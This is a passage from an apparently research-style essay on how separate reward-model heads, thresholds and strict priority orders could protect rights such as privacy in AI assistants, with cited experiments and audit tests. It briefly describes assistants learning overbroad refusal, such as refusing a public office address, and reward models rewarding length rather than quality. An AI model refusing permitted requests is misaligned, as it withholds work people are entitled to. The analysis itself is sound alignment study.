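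Because slack is relative to the best option available, the choice between two responses can depend on a third. Suppose the assistant drafts only the full profile and the public facts. The best privacy score is then 5, so a slack of 5 admits the profile, and the assistant publishes the home address. If it also drafted a refusal, it would choose the public facts instead. A threshold of 4 avoids this reversal because it selects the public facts in both cases.

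Thresholds also have an advantage over the limits used in constrained training. If every available draft scores below 4 for privacy, none satisfies the limit, but a thresholded order still picks the most private draft.

But the threshold has to apply to each response separately. If the developer averages the privacy scores first and then applies the threshold, every policy with an average of at least 4 ties on privacy. The most informative of these policies publishes the profile in two thirds of cases and refuses in the rest, which is the same result as under the limit on average privacy.

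The developer also has to justify the threshold, a task that ranking the values was supposed to spare her. With a threshold of 4, a draft that scores 3.9 for privacy and 10 for information loses to a refusal that scores 1 for information. If the draft scored 4 for privacy, it would win. No amount of information can make up for the missing tenth of a point, yet extra privacy above the threshold is worth nothing. It is hard to see why privacy itself should change in importance so abruptly, although a clear rule against giving out addresses might justify a cut-off there.

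Thresholds also cause technical problems. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) write in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier thresholded methods were heuristics without guarantees and could fail to reach the goal. Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The equation doesn't apply here. If a threshold covers a whole conversation, for example, the best next message depends on how much the assistant has already revealed. This is less of a problem for a system that gives one answer and stops. Tercan and Prabhu propose a different algorithm, which improves the most important unmet objective while preserving those ranked above it.

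### Safety before reward in simulated robots

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, tested a form of strict priority on simulated robots and cars. Their agents learn from recorded data because trial and error can damage real machines. Training first reduces unsafe behavior, then raises the reward. Because the second phase could undo the first, it also penalizes unsafe behavior. A Lagrange multiplier ties this penalty to a limit on unsafe behavior, as in constrained training, so the second phase still trains on a weighted sum of the reward and the penalty.

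Yang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the data, that the safety phase exceeds the threshold by no more than an error that shrinks as the data grow. Four times as much data roughly halves the error bound. They also compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 tasks. It was one of three that kept the cost below the threshold on every task. These are the averages for those three, with cost as a share of the threshold:

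| Method | Reward, five tasks | Cost, five tasks | Reward, other seven | Cost, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward but also had the highest cost of the three. Yang and colleagues consider that acceptable because they count every cost below the threshold as equally safe. Someone who strictly ranked low cost above reward would choose FISOR, so LexiSafe's advantage depends as much on the threshold as on the priority order.

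A second experiment used a driving simulator with separate costs for crashing and for speeding. Yang and colleagues trained one version to prioritize avoiding crashes and another to prioritize avoiding speeding. Each version reduced its higher-priority cost first, then the other cost, and only then raised the reward. They also trained ordinary agents on a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on speeding and weights from 10 to 5,000 on crashes. None of these weights reliably kept the costs within their limits. This is good evidence that, at least in this simulator, training in phases can enforce a priority order that weighting the costs does not.

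### Strict priority in a language model

Researchers at the AI company Cohere applied the idea to a language model with about 30 billion parameters. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, first trained specialist versions of the model, such as one for correct reasoning and one for short answers. They then used the specialists to teach a student that started from the same model:

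1. The student writes eight answers to a math problem, and each answer receives a score on every objective.
2. The method checks the objectives in order of priority. A yes-or-no objective such as correctness fails if the answer is wrong, and a graded one such as conciseness fails if the answer scores below the average of the eight.
3. The first objective that fails determines which specialist corrects the answer. If none fails, the student learns nothing new from that answer.
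4. The method removes any part of the correction that opposes what a higher-priority specialist would teach.

A correction in the last step is a list of score changes, one for each word the student could write next. Suppose the conciseness specialist would change two words' scores by (−1, 2) and the reasoning specialist by (1, 0). They conflict on the first word, so the method reduces the conciseness correction to (0, 2). It leaves corrections that don't conflict unchanged.

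The main test had four specialists and five objectives. Jang and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's improvement over the starting model the student kept. The table also shows a version without the fourth step, and a simpler method that adds up the rewards but gives wrong answers nothing for reasoning or conciseness:

| Objective, in order of priority | Full method | Without removing conflicts | Added rewards, correct answers only |
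|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90.6% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 88.6% | 69.5% | 55.7% |
| Checking the answer | −6.8% | −18.4% | 3.2% |
| Efficient reasoning | −2.4% | 4.3% | 30.8% |
| Conciseness | 28.0% | 39.7% | 25.2% |

None of the competing methods kept more than 57.1 percent of the gain in correct answers or 63.5 percent of the gain in correct reasoning. One of them, GDPO with equal weights, cut accuracy from 71.1 to 55.9 percent as its average answer shrank from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens. When Jang and colleagues assigned specialists at random, the student also ended up less accurate than the starting model. Choosing the specialist by priority helps, but it beat the simpler method on correct answers only after the fourth step removed the conflicts.

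The percentages make the advantage look larger than it is. The best specialist was only about 4 points more accurate than the starting model, so keeping 90.6 percent of that gain gave an accuracy of 74.8 percent, against 73.4 percent for the simpler method. The standard errors on the two retained gains are 15.0 and 9.5 percentage points, and each gain comes from a single training run. Jang and colleagues repeated training only for the version with two specialists, and its three runs kept between 89 and 120 percent of the gain in correct answers.

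The student also became slightly worse than the starting model at checking its answers and at reasoning efficiently. Jang and colleagues accept this because both objectives rank below correctness. They acknowledge that strict priority can leave the objectives at the bottom of the list with too little training. If 80 percent of answers passed each check, only 41 percent would reach the fifth. They suggest remedies including guaranteeing each objective a minimum share of the training and making the order less strict.

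They call the method a local heuristic and do not claim that the finished model is optimal in the strict order. The objectives all concern the correctness and style of mathematical answers. To use the method for a journalist's assistant, a developer could make the first check a yes-or-no question, such as whether a draft reveals a home address. A draft that gave only the public facts would pass, and training could then make such drafts more informative. If a draft failed, training would move the student toward what the privacy specialist writes, so a specialist that had learned only to refuse would teach the student to refuse too.

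### Strict priority in the labels

A developer can also apply strict priority when preparing the comparisons and then train an ordinary scalar score on them. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this for a system that answers legal questions from retrieved documents. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave each one six sets of passages, three of which lacked the relevant passage. Four language models answered every version. Another language model then labeled the 2,400 answers on four qualities, and the first quality on which two answers differed decided which was better:

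1. whether the model answered or declined to answer,
2. whether the passages support the answer,
3. whether its legal conclusion is correct,
4. whether it is complete.

If the relevant passage was missing, only the first quality counted, and declining to answer was better. Of the 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and Franzone and colleagues discarded the ties. Broad categories prevent tiny differences from deciding a comparison, but under this order an answer that follows the passages to a wrong legal conclusion still beats a correct answer with one unsupported side remark.

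Franzone and colleagues trained their models on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Each pair records only which answer won, so a win on completeness counts as much as a win on support from the passages. The order of priority affects the score only by determining which answer wins each pair.

Training on the original pairs taught the models little about that order. An 8-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in 59.3 percent of test pairs before training and 61.9 percent after it. One problem was that refusals are short, so a model could learn to judge length instead of quality. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote the rejected answers and the refusals to balance their lengths, accuracy rose to 81.8 percent. Adding pairs from a general data set raised it to 84.9 percent, which means the model still reversed the intended order in about one pair in seven.

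The same model also improved on questions about American housing law, from 54.2 to 70.4 percent. Franzone and colleagues did not have legal experts check the labels, and they tested only whether the models rank answers correctly, not whether the models write better ones. They describe their order as one way among others to define a good legal answer.

### When two rights conflict

Ranking correctness above brevity has a clear justification for mathematical answers. Jang and colleagues argue that good presentation can't redeem a wrong solution, so brevity is worth little without correctness. The value of information doesn't depend on privacy in this way. A full profile is still useful to the journalist after it has exposed its subject, so the two values conflict.

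Strict priority is less suited to values that share no scale than it may seem. It never converts one value into the other, but it makes a stronger comparison than any weight does, because it ranks the smallest gain in privacy above the largest gain in information. It also leaves nothing unranked. The editor judged neither the full profile nor the refusal better, but putting privacy first ranks every refusal above the profile. If she has no reason to prefer the refusal in this case, it is hard to see what reason she could have to prefer it in every case.

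A defender of strict priority can answer that a ranking doesn't need a common unit. Chang's example of the punishment policy and the parking ticket showed that values can be ranked without one if some further consideration supports the ranking. Irreversibility might be that consideration here, since the assistant can supply missing information later but can't take back an address it has disclosed. For absolute rights, the law sets the order, so an assistant asked to help torture a prisoner doesn't have to weigh how useful its answer would be.

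Neither reason supports a fixed order between two qualified rights. Withholding information can also be irreversible, for example when voters learn about a candidate's fraud only after the election. And under the law, a restriction on either right must be necessary and proportionate in the circumstances, but a fixed order settles the conflict before those circumstances are examined. The training method can't supply a reason either, since LexiSafe followed the order that put speeding first just as it followed the one that put crashes first.

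The order could instead depend on the situation, as Wray and colleagues' model allows. Franzone and colleagues use a simple version, in which the qualities that count depend on whether the relevant passage is present. A newsroom assistant could put privacy first for private people and information first for officials acting in their public role. Each condition can have its own justification, and another condition could cover the landlord who runs an illegal business from home.

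Someone would still have to decide whether the landlord meets that condition, perhaps based only on the journalist's allegation. The order also remains absolute within each condition. If information came first for this landlord, the assistant would release his medical history along with his address whenever that made the answer more informative.

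## Testing what separate heads preserve for rights

If an assistant gives a journalist the landlord's address, the landlord may ask what happened to his right to privacy. A reward model with a privacy head at least gave that right a score of its own. Whether the score preserved anything that matters depends on how it affected the outcome, which five questions can help to test:

1. Can an auditor see when another value has overridden a right?
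2. Can a large enough gain in another value make up for any loss of protection?
3. Does the system protect each affected person, or only the average?
4. Can people change the balance after training?
5. Does the system register a conflict between values, and does anything follow, such as an explanation or a question to the user?

### Answers for five designs

The table covers the simplest version of each design: one learned score, separate heads summed with fixed weights, a policy that accepts new weights, a separate limit for each right, and a strict order of values.

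| Question | One score | Summed heads | Adjustable weights | Limits | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an auditor see the override? | No: the score merges the values | Yes: the heads show the loss and the gain that outweighed it | Yes: the weights also show the exchange rate | Yes: the response exceeds a stated limit | Yes: the order shows which value lost |
| Can a gain make up for any loss? | Often: nothing in training forbids it | Yes: every loss has a price | Yes: whoever sets the weights sets the price | Only down to the limit, if it covers each response | Not for the top value, but any gain there outweighs any loss below it |
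| Does it protect each person? | No: training raises an average | No: training raises an average | No: training raises an average | Only if the limit covers each response | Only for the top value, and only if the order applies to each response |
| Can the balance change after training? | No: the policy needs retraining | No: new weights need a retrained policy | Yes: the policy accepts new weights | Usually not: a new limit needs retraining | Usually not: a new order needs retraining |
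| Does it register conflict and respond? | No: a conflict can look like a tie | The heads register it, but the sum discards it | The heads register it, but the weights settle it | It registers a breach, not a conflict | No: the order settles the matter in advance |

The answers about visibility assume that each head measures what its name suggests and that the developer keeps the scores. The second row also has exceptions. If a single score equals the lower of two values, a gain in one doesn't make up for a loss in the other. A limit on average privacy still allows the mixture of full profiles and refusals that exposes many people.

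Adjustable weights are useful only to the extent that the policy follows them. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two ways to reach a new balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. One uses the model trained on the weights closest to the new ones, and the other blends the two closest models. Neither consistently matched a model trained directly on the new weights, so each new setting should be tested separately.

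All of the designs need a rule from the developer before they respond to a conflict. With separate heads, the rule could be to ask the user a question whenever each of the two leading drafts beats the other by several points on a different head. If those drafts were the full profile and the refusal, the assistant would ask why the journalist needs the address. It wouldn't ask if the drafts were nearly identical. The assistant couldn't apply this rule if it had only a single score for each draft.

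### Changing one value at a time

An evaluator can test a head with pairs of responses that differ in only one value. For privacy, she could write the same answer twice, once with a person's home address and once with their employer's address. The privacy score should be lower for the answer with the home address. Swapping the address instead of deleting it keeps the length the same, so a head that only rewards short answers will not pass. In a second set of pairs, she could add a public fact to one response, which should raise the information score and leave the privacy score unchanged.

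The software library *reward-lens* includes tests of this kind for length, confident wording, formatting, flattery and repetition. It calculates the effect by dividing the average change in score by the standard deviation of the changes. If the home address lowers the privacy score by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is −2. In a trial, confident wording had an effect of 2.40 on ArmoRM's score and −2.08 on the score from Skywork-Reward, a single-score model. Each figure comes from only two pairs, and *reward-lens* recommends at least 30 for a reliable result.

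To test equal treatment, the evaluator could change only the name or ethnicity of the person in the request. She should also test whether a head penalizes the mere mention of a group. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models, including ArmoRM, to score every possible one-token answer (about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words for some minority groups ranked near the bottom, close to words for violent crimes in one model and to fragments of computer code in another.

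Christian and colleagues suggest that training data may be the cause, because groups often targeted by abuse appear disproportionately in responses that labelers rejected. A head that has learned this pattern could score well on a hate speech test while discouraging the assistant from discussing the people hate speech harms. The ten models, even those from the same developer, also ranked the answers quite differently, so a good result for one head is weak evidence about another with the same name.

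Evaluators can also overlook a right altogether. *reward-lens* calculates how well a set of tests covers each quality. If two tests have coverage scores of 0.5 and 0.6 for privacy, their combined coverage is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.8. A right that no test targets has a coverage of zero. The underlying theory predicts that training will worsen whatever the evaluation fails to cover. Researchers could test this by leaving a quality out of the evaluation, training a model and checking whether that quality gets worse, but *reward-lens* lists this experiment as future work.

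### How much correlated heads add

Even a head that passes these tests may add little if its scores correlate strongly with another head's. If the correlation is 0.9, a linear fit on one head's scores explains 81 percent (0.9²) of the variance in the other's, leaving 19 percent unexplained.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report correlations between human ratings of helpfulness and four other qualities, for their own data set and for the earlier HelpSteer. Tsoi and Dönmez measured the same correlations in ArmoRM's scores for responses from a small language model:

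| Quality compared with helpfulness | HelpSteer ratings | HelpSteer2 ratings | ArmoRM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.16 |

A linear fit on ArmoRM's helpfulness head leaves only about 4 percent of the variance in correctness unexplained, compared with 11 percent in the HelpSteer2 ratings. The columns cover different responses, so this doesn't prove that the heads blur distinctions that people make, but the gap for coherence is large enough to investigate.

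Correlations also depend on which responses the evaluator samples. Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2, probably because almost all the newer responses were coherent. For the same reason, a privacy head might look redundant on algebra questions but matter a great deal on questions about people.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that the combined scores for separate qualities rise with overall preference, because better responses tend to score higher on several qualities at once. This is plausible for correctness and coherence, but information and privacy have a correlation of −0.99 across the journalist's three original responses. A linear fit could predict either score almost perfectly from the other, yet dropping the privacy head would leave a reward that always favors the full profile. The 19 percent calculation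 measures how predictable a head is, so evaluators also need to check the sign of the correlation.

A strong positive correlation between privacy and usefulness scores can hide rare violations. Suppose the privacy score equals the usefulness score in 99 of 100 responses and falls five standard deviations below it in the other. If these drops are unrelated to usefulness, the correlation is still about 0.90. Every serious violation is then in the small share of variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained.

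Correlations don't reliably predict the effect of training either. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on helpfulness together with a second quality, using several weightings for each pair. On HelpSteer, a dataset rated by people, helpfulness improved together with correctness and with coherence at every weighting. On UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, helpfulness correlated at 0.81 to 0.88 with honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, but all three scored lower after training than before at every weighting.

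Much of that decline came from long, repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition, average length roughly halved and the UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. An evaluator who saw only the first scores might have blamed the decline on a conflict between honesty and helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Removing a head and raising the stakes

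The most direct way to test whether a head matters is to replace its score with a constant, retrain the assistant and compare the two versions. In a weighted sum, a constant adds the same amount to every response, so it cannot affect their ranking. With twice as much weight on privacy as on information, the refusal ranks first and the full profile last, but replacing the privacy score with a constant reverses that order.

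If the assistant behaves the same without the head, the head may have had too little weight, or another head may have penalized the same responses. A general safety head, for example, might also penalize home addresses. The evaluator can test for this overlap by replacing both heads, and she should repeat the training several times because results vary between runs. If the scoring rule takes the lower of two scores, the constant that replaces a head has to be high, or it may become the lower score.

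Another test keeps the privacy score below its limit and raises the information score. If the limit is 4, each test response could include a home address and score 1 on privacy. With equal weights, such a response beats the public-facts response, which totals 10, once its information score passes 9. With double weight on privacy, it would need more than 13. That is impossible on a scale that ends at 10, but many learned heads have no fixed maximum. Under a limit on each response, or a strict order with a threshold of 4, no information score lets it win.

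For constrained training, the evaluator should test the finished assistant, because the penalty for a violation changes during training. She could write requests in which the address is increasingly useful, from a human-interest story to a fraud investigation, and record how often the assistant reveals it. If the right were absolute, the rate should stay at zero. Privacy is a qualified right, so some increase may be lawful, and she also needs to check whether each disclosure was justified.

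### Looking inside the reward model

Interpretability research might show whether separate heads rely on different parts of the network. *reward-lens* splits ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward into 64 components each and calculates how much each component contributes to the score. It then lists, for each kind of response pair, such as pairs about safety or pairs about correctness, the ten components that appear most often among the largest contributors. Any two of these lists share nine or ten components in Skywork-Reward and six to eight in ArmoRM.

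This is weak evidence that ArmoRM keeps the qualities separate. The library averages ArmoRM's 19 heads by default, so the lists compare kinds of response pair, not individual heads. ArmoRM's developers also left the shared network unchanged when they trained the heads, so that training could not have separated anything inside the network.

A component's contribution also doesn't show how the score would change without it, so *reward-lens* replaces the component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one and measures the change. In one Skywork-Reward example, the largest contribution, 5.6 points, came from the last layer, but replacing a component in the first layer had the largest effect, about 30 points. Other parts of the network can make up for a change in a late layer more easily than for one at the start.

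In six such tests, three for each reward model, a component's rank by contribution did not predict its rank by effect. Each test used a single pair of responses, so the individual figures may not replicate, but the mismatch is a good reason to rely on experiments instead of contributions. *reward-lens* also proposes, but has not yet run, an experiment that would remove an unwanted quality from a reward model, retrain an assistant and check whether the assistant's behavior changes too.

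### From the heads to the finished assistant

The heads affect training, but the finished policy normally does not include them, so the assistant writes its answers without computing a privacy score. Christian and colleagues describe reward models as intermediaries that developers typically treat as disposable.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tested whether priorities carry over from people to reward models and then to language models. They used two sets of human comparisons about safety and 21 principles, including respect for human rights, protection of free speech and helpfulness. Their method had four steps:

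1. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each principle, or whether neither did.
2. For pairs on which principles disagreed, they recorded which principles the human labelers' choices favored.
3. They used these results to rank the principles by priority, much as chess ratings rank players by their wins.
4. They repeated this for each model and measured how many pairs of principles it ranked in the opposite order from the labelers.

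A figure of 0 percent means the same order and 100 percent the reverse:

| Model | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral reward model | 21% | 16% |
| Llama assistant before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama assistant after RLHF | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral assistant before RLHF | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral assistant after RLHF | 44% | 48% |

The reward models learned an order fairly close to the labelers' order, but RLHF brought neither assistant closer to it. The small increases after training are within the margin of error.

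An important weakness of the experiment is that Buyl and colleagues asked the assistants to choose between two responses, whereas RLHF trains them to write responses. When the principles that favored either response all favored the same one, the trained Llama assistant still chose the other 67 percent of the time on the first data set, which is worse than guessing. It may have been bad at comparing responses, and the responses it writes might follow the labelers' priorities more closely. The results are a reason to test the finished assistant directly, but they don't show that RLHF fails to pass on the labelers' priorities.

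An auditor could use the same method to examine rights by taking pairs in which free expression and privacy favor different responses and counting how often each prevails. Buyl and colleagues call a principle absolute if it wins every conflict with another principle, and no principle did in the human comparisons. Free speech ranked low in the first data set, where labelers were judging harmlessness. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to give free expression a low priority, even if nobody intended it to.

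A record of scores is therefore not evidence of why the assistant acts as it does. Suppose refusals to reveal home addresses received high privacy scores in training. The assistant may have learned to protect private addresses, or to refuse every request that contains a person's name. An evaluator can test which by asking for the public address of a named senator's office. If the assistant refuses that too, it has learned something broader than privacy.

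A developer could keep the reward model running and use it to choose among drafts. The record would then show why the system selected a draft, but still not why the assistant wrote it. The system could also use the heads to trigger a question to the user when values conflict.

### Heads and labels for human rights

ArmoRM and the reward models trained on HelpSteer2 have no head trained on human rights norms. Safe RLHF covers privacy violations, but only as part of its single cost score. Buyl and colleagues used principles that mention human rights and free speech, but GPT-4o applied them, and no reward head learned them. The results for existing heads therefore support only indirect conclusions about rights.

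Suitable data can also be hard to find. HelpSteer2's guidelines told annotators to skip any example that contained personal information, such as a name, address or phone number. That protected the people concerned but removed the examples most useful for training a privacy head. Developers could use fictional people instead, as long as the cases were realistic enough for annotators to judge.

A strong argument for separate heads is that each can have labels suited to its subject. Coyne's distinction between questions of fact and questions for representatives of the public also affects who should stay in the annotator pool. A developer can reasonably remove annotators who often misjudge whether a response reveals a home address, but removing representatives because they disagree would undermine the representatives' authority to decide.

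HelpSteer2's process for collecting ratings would suit only the factual question. HelpSteer2 kept the three most similar ratings when a sample had more than three, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and dropped about 10 percent of the samples because their helpfulness ratings differed widely. These steps make ratings more reliable, but applying them to questions about rights could remove reasonable disagreement before training begins.

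Coyne acknowledges that separate labels don't settle how much each value should count. He replies that every method faces this problem, since a single reward already weights the values implicitly. Developers can ask who should settle conflicts between values, just as they ask who should label each one. A privacy lawyer might be the right person to say whether a disclosure is lawful, while a representative panel might be better suited to decide how cautious a public assistant should be when the law allows it either to disclose or to withhold.

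Separate heads can also help an auditor judge whether an intrusion was necessary. Courts reviewing a restriction on a qualified right often ask whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved the same aim. The press-office draft scored higher on both values than the draft with the private phone number, so an auditor with both scores can see that revealing the number was unnecessary. With a single score, the press-office draft might still rank higher, but the auditor couldn't tell that it was better on both values. If no draft is better on both, the heads can't show whether the intrusion was proportionate.

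A head's name can also mislead people. Coyne warns that developers may appear to hand responsibility to experts or representatives while keeping control. Buyl and colleagues use "alignment-washing" for processes that create a false sense of ethical compliance. A head called "human rights" would risk both problems if its labels came from general safety ratings.

### A score and a claim

Spizzirri argues that "multi-objective methods defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it." A system can keep a set of options without ranking them, but it has to pick one when it acts. Spizzirri sees three ways to do that: apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which would be impractical at scale.

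This criticism applies to summed heads, whose weights always set an exchange rate between values. But it leaves out Chang's point that people can rank options without a common unit, as an editor does when she forbids the release of home addresses. Asking a person every time is also unnecessary if most choices involve no conflict. Buyl and colleagues found conflicts among their principles in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Asking about all of these would still be a burden, but a developer could ask only about serious conflicts between rights.

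A deeper objection is that a score measures an amount of protection, whereas a right is a claim that a person holds against others. The person can often waive that claim. If the landlord agrees to have his address published, the same answer no longer violates his privacy, although it reveals just as much. A head that takes only the request and the response as input can't account for his consent unless the text mentions it. Claims also belong to particular people, so giving one person extra privacy doesn't make up for disclosing another person's address.

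Even if disclosure was right, the journalist might still owe the landlord a chance to respond before publication. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that when two obligations conflict and a person justifiably acts on one, the other can leave a moral remainder, such as regret or a duty to explain or make amends. A weighted sum can't represent such a duty, because once the more useful response is chosen, the points it lost on privacy have no further effect.

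Some philosophers reject this idea and hold that a person who makes a justified choice owes nothing further, even if they regret it. Human rights law gives this view limited support, since interfering with a qualified right is not a violation if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. But defending an interference on those grounds requires giving reasons for it, which a score does not provide.

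Developers can build some of what the landlord is owed into the system. Labelers could prefer responses that disclose only what the story requires and that advise the journalist to contact the landlord first. If the developer keeps the privacy head running, the system could also send cases where the chosen response gets a low privacy score to a reviewer, who can hear the landlord's objection and have the address removed from later answers.
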